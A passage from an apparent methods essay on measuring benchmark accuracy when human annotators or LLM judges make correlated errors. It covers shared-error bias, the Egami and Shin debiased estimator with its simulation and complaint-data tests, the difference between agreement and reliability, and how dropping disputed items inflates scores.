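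Shared errors make the method overrate the labellers who share them. Suppose three labellers are each 80% accurate. If their errors are independent, each pair agrees on 68% of items. If the first two share half their errors, they agree on 80%, and the method estimates their accuracy at 89% and the third's at 73%, so the labeller with independent errors appears to be the worst. If all three pairs agreed on 80%, the method would estimate 89% for all three labellers. In a benchmark, the overrated pair could be one language model's answer key and another model's answers.

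Adding more labellers does not necessarily solve the problem. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) studies judges whose votes all depend on a shared hidden factor. It proves that combining their votes as if they were independent can remain worse than the best possible method, no matter how many judges there are. Asking one model repeatedly is even less useful. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that errors in repeated ratings were correlated for every model and prompt it tested. On a balanced dataset, ten ratings carried as much information as one or two independent ones, and the standard method underestimated error rates and gave intervals that were too narrow.

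### Allowing for causes that the evaluator can observe

In *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, Egami and Shin (2026) weaken the independence assumption. Their method requires at least three labellers whose errors are independent given the true label and the observed features of each item, such as its length, language or a numerical summary of its text. For example, the labellers may all do worse on long texts, as long as the analysis includes length.

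The method first estimates how each labeller's sensitivity and specificity vary with these features. It then converts each label, coded as 0 or 1, into

(label + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction applied to one item. The corrected value can be below 0 or above 1, but on average it equals the true label. The method multiplies these values in pairs and in threes, then takes three times the average pair product minus twice the average triple product. With these weights, a small mistake in one labeller's estimated error rates does not bias the combined estimate.

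Egami and Shin first tested the method on simulated labels for 12,973 political advertisements, whose errors were independent by design. They estimated a regression coefficient for the difference in tone between Facebook and television, whose true value was 1.314. With three labellers, majority voting had an average bias of 0.186, and its 95% intervals contained the true value 1.8% of the time. The new method had a bias of 0.002, and its intervals contained the true value 94.8% of the time. With 15 labellers, majority voting still had a bias of 0.085.

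The second test used real labels from GPT-4.1, GPT-4 and Llama-4 for 1,412 online complaints in China, so the models' errors were no longer guaranteed to be independent. It estimated how accusations of wrongdoing affected whether officials passed a complaint on to their superiors. The coefficient was −1.04 with expert labels for all the complaints and −0.84 with the new method, which used no expert labels. In repeated resamples, the new method's 95% intervals contained the expert result 86.2% of the time, compared with 15 to 57% for single models. With 500 expert labels, a method related to PPI reached 98.1%.

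Shared errors may explain why the new method fell short of 95%. Egami and Shin recommend treating models from one family as a single group and using at least three groups. Their test would have only two groups by this rule, because GPT-4.1 and GPT-4 would count as one.

Models from different families may not be independent enough either. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading judges from different companies, but only 0.07 between a leading judge and a small open one. Differences in capability may therefore reduce error correlation more than differences in developer, although wrong reference labels could explain part of this gap. Adjusting for item difficulty, which they measured from the small judges' errors, barely changed the correlation between leading judges on RewardBench 2 and lowered it only from 0.42 to 0.38 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Difficulty measured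 this way may explain little of why these judges err together.

With four or more labellers, the data provide more proportions than the model has unknowns, so an evaluator can test whether the model fits. A poor fit is evidence against the assumptions, but a good fit does not confirm them because, as the FDA warns, different models of this kind can fit equally well and still give very different error rates. The FDA recommends reporting results under several sets of assumptions. When independence is seriously in doubt, Egami and Shin advise collecting some expert labels. The evaluator then does not need to assume independence if they use the new method only to predict the missing labels and correct its average error with a random expert sample, as in PPI.

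### Why agreement is not reliability

Annotators' agreement can also mislead an evaluator who wants to correct for attenuation. If two annotators' ratings contain independent errors of equal variance, the correlation between the ratings equals the reliability ratio, λ. If their errors share a common part with variance σ_d² and each also has a separate part with variance σ_e², the correlation becomes

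(σ_Y² + σ_d²) / (σ_Y² + σ_d² + σ_e²)

The correlation between two annotators' ratings includes their shared error along with the true variation. With σ_Y² = 1 and shared and individual error variances of 0.25 each, the correlation is 0.83, but λ is only 0.67. Suppose an exact measure of something else has a correlation of 0.50 with one annotator's ratings. Dividing by √0.67 gives the true correlation of 0.61, but dividing by √0.83 gives only 0.55. Averaging more annotators widens the gap between the correlation and λ. The correlation between the averages of two large panels approaches 1, while λ cannot exceed 1/1.25 = 0.8.

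Alkhattab and Bokhary cite a study in which two specialists independently read 1,717 dental X-rays and agreed on 78% of teeth. Both specialists would miss any lesion that the X-ray did not show, and that would count as agreement. A third reader of the same images would not reveal the error.

### What happens when evaluators drop disputed items

Some benchmark makers keep only the items on which annotators agree. This removes many label errors, but it also changes what the score measures, because disputed items tend to be harder.

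In the earlier two-class example, 80% of the items were easy and 20% hard, and the model was right on 98% of the easy items and 65% of the hard ones, so its true accuracy was 91.4%. If annotators disagree on 5% of the easy items and 50% of the hard ones, dropping the disputed items removes 14% of the benchmark. The model's accuracy on the remaining items is 94.2%, even if all their labels are correct. A second model that is equally accurate on the easy items but right on 80% of the hard ones would rise from 94.4% to 95.9%, so the gap between the models would shrink from 3.0 points to 1.7.

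The FDA warns against the same practice in medical studies, where leaving out difficult patients makes a test look better than it is in actual use. When some test results are neither positive nor negative, it suggests calculating performance twice, once counting them all as positive and once counting them all as negative. An evaluator could likewise count all the disputed items first as wrong and then as right, which would put the first model's accuracy in the example between 81% and 95%. The range is wide, but it includes the true 91.4% and shows how much the disputed items could change the score. A random audit that includes these items can narrow the range if the reviewers can establish their true labels.
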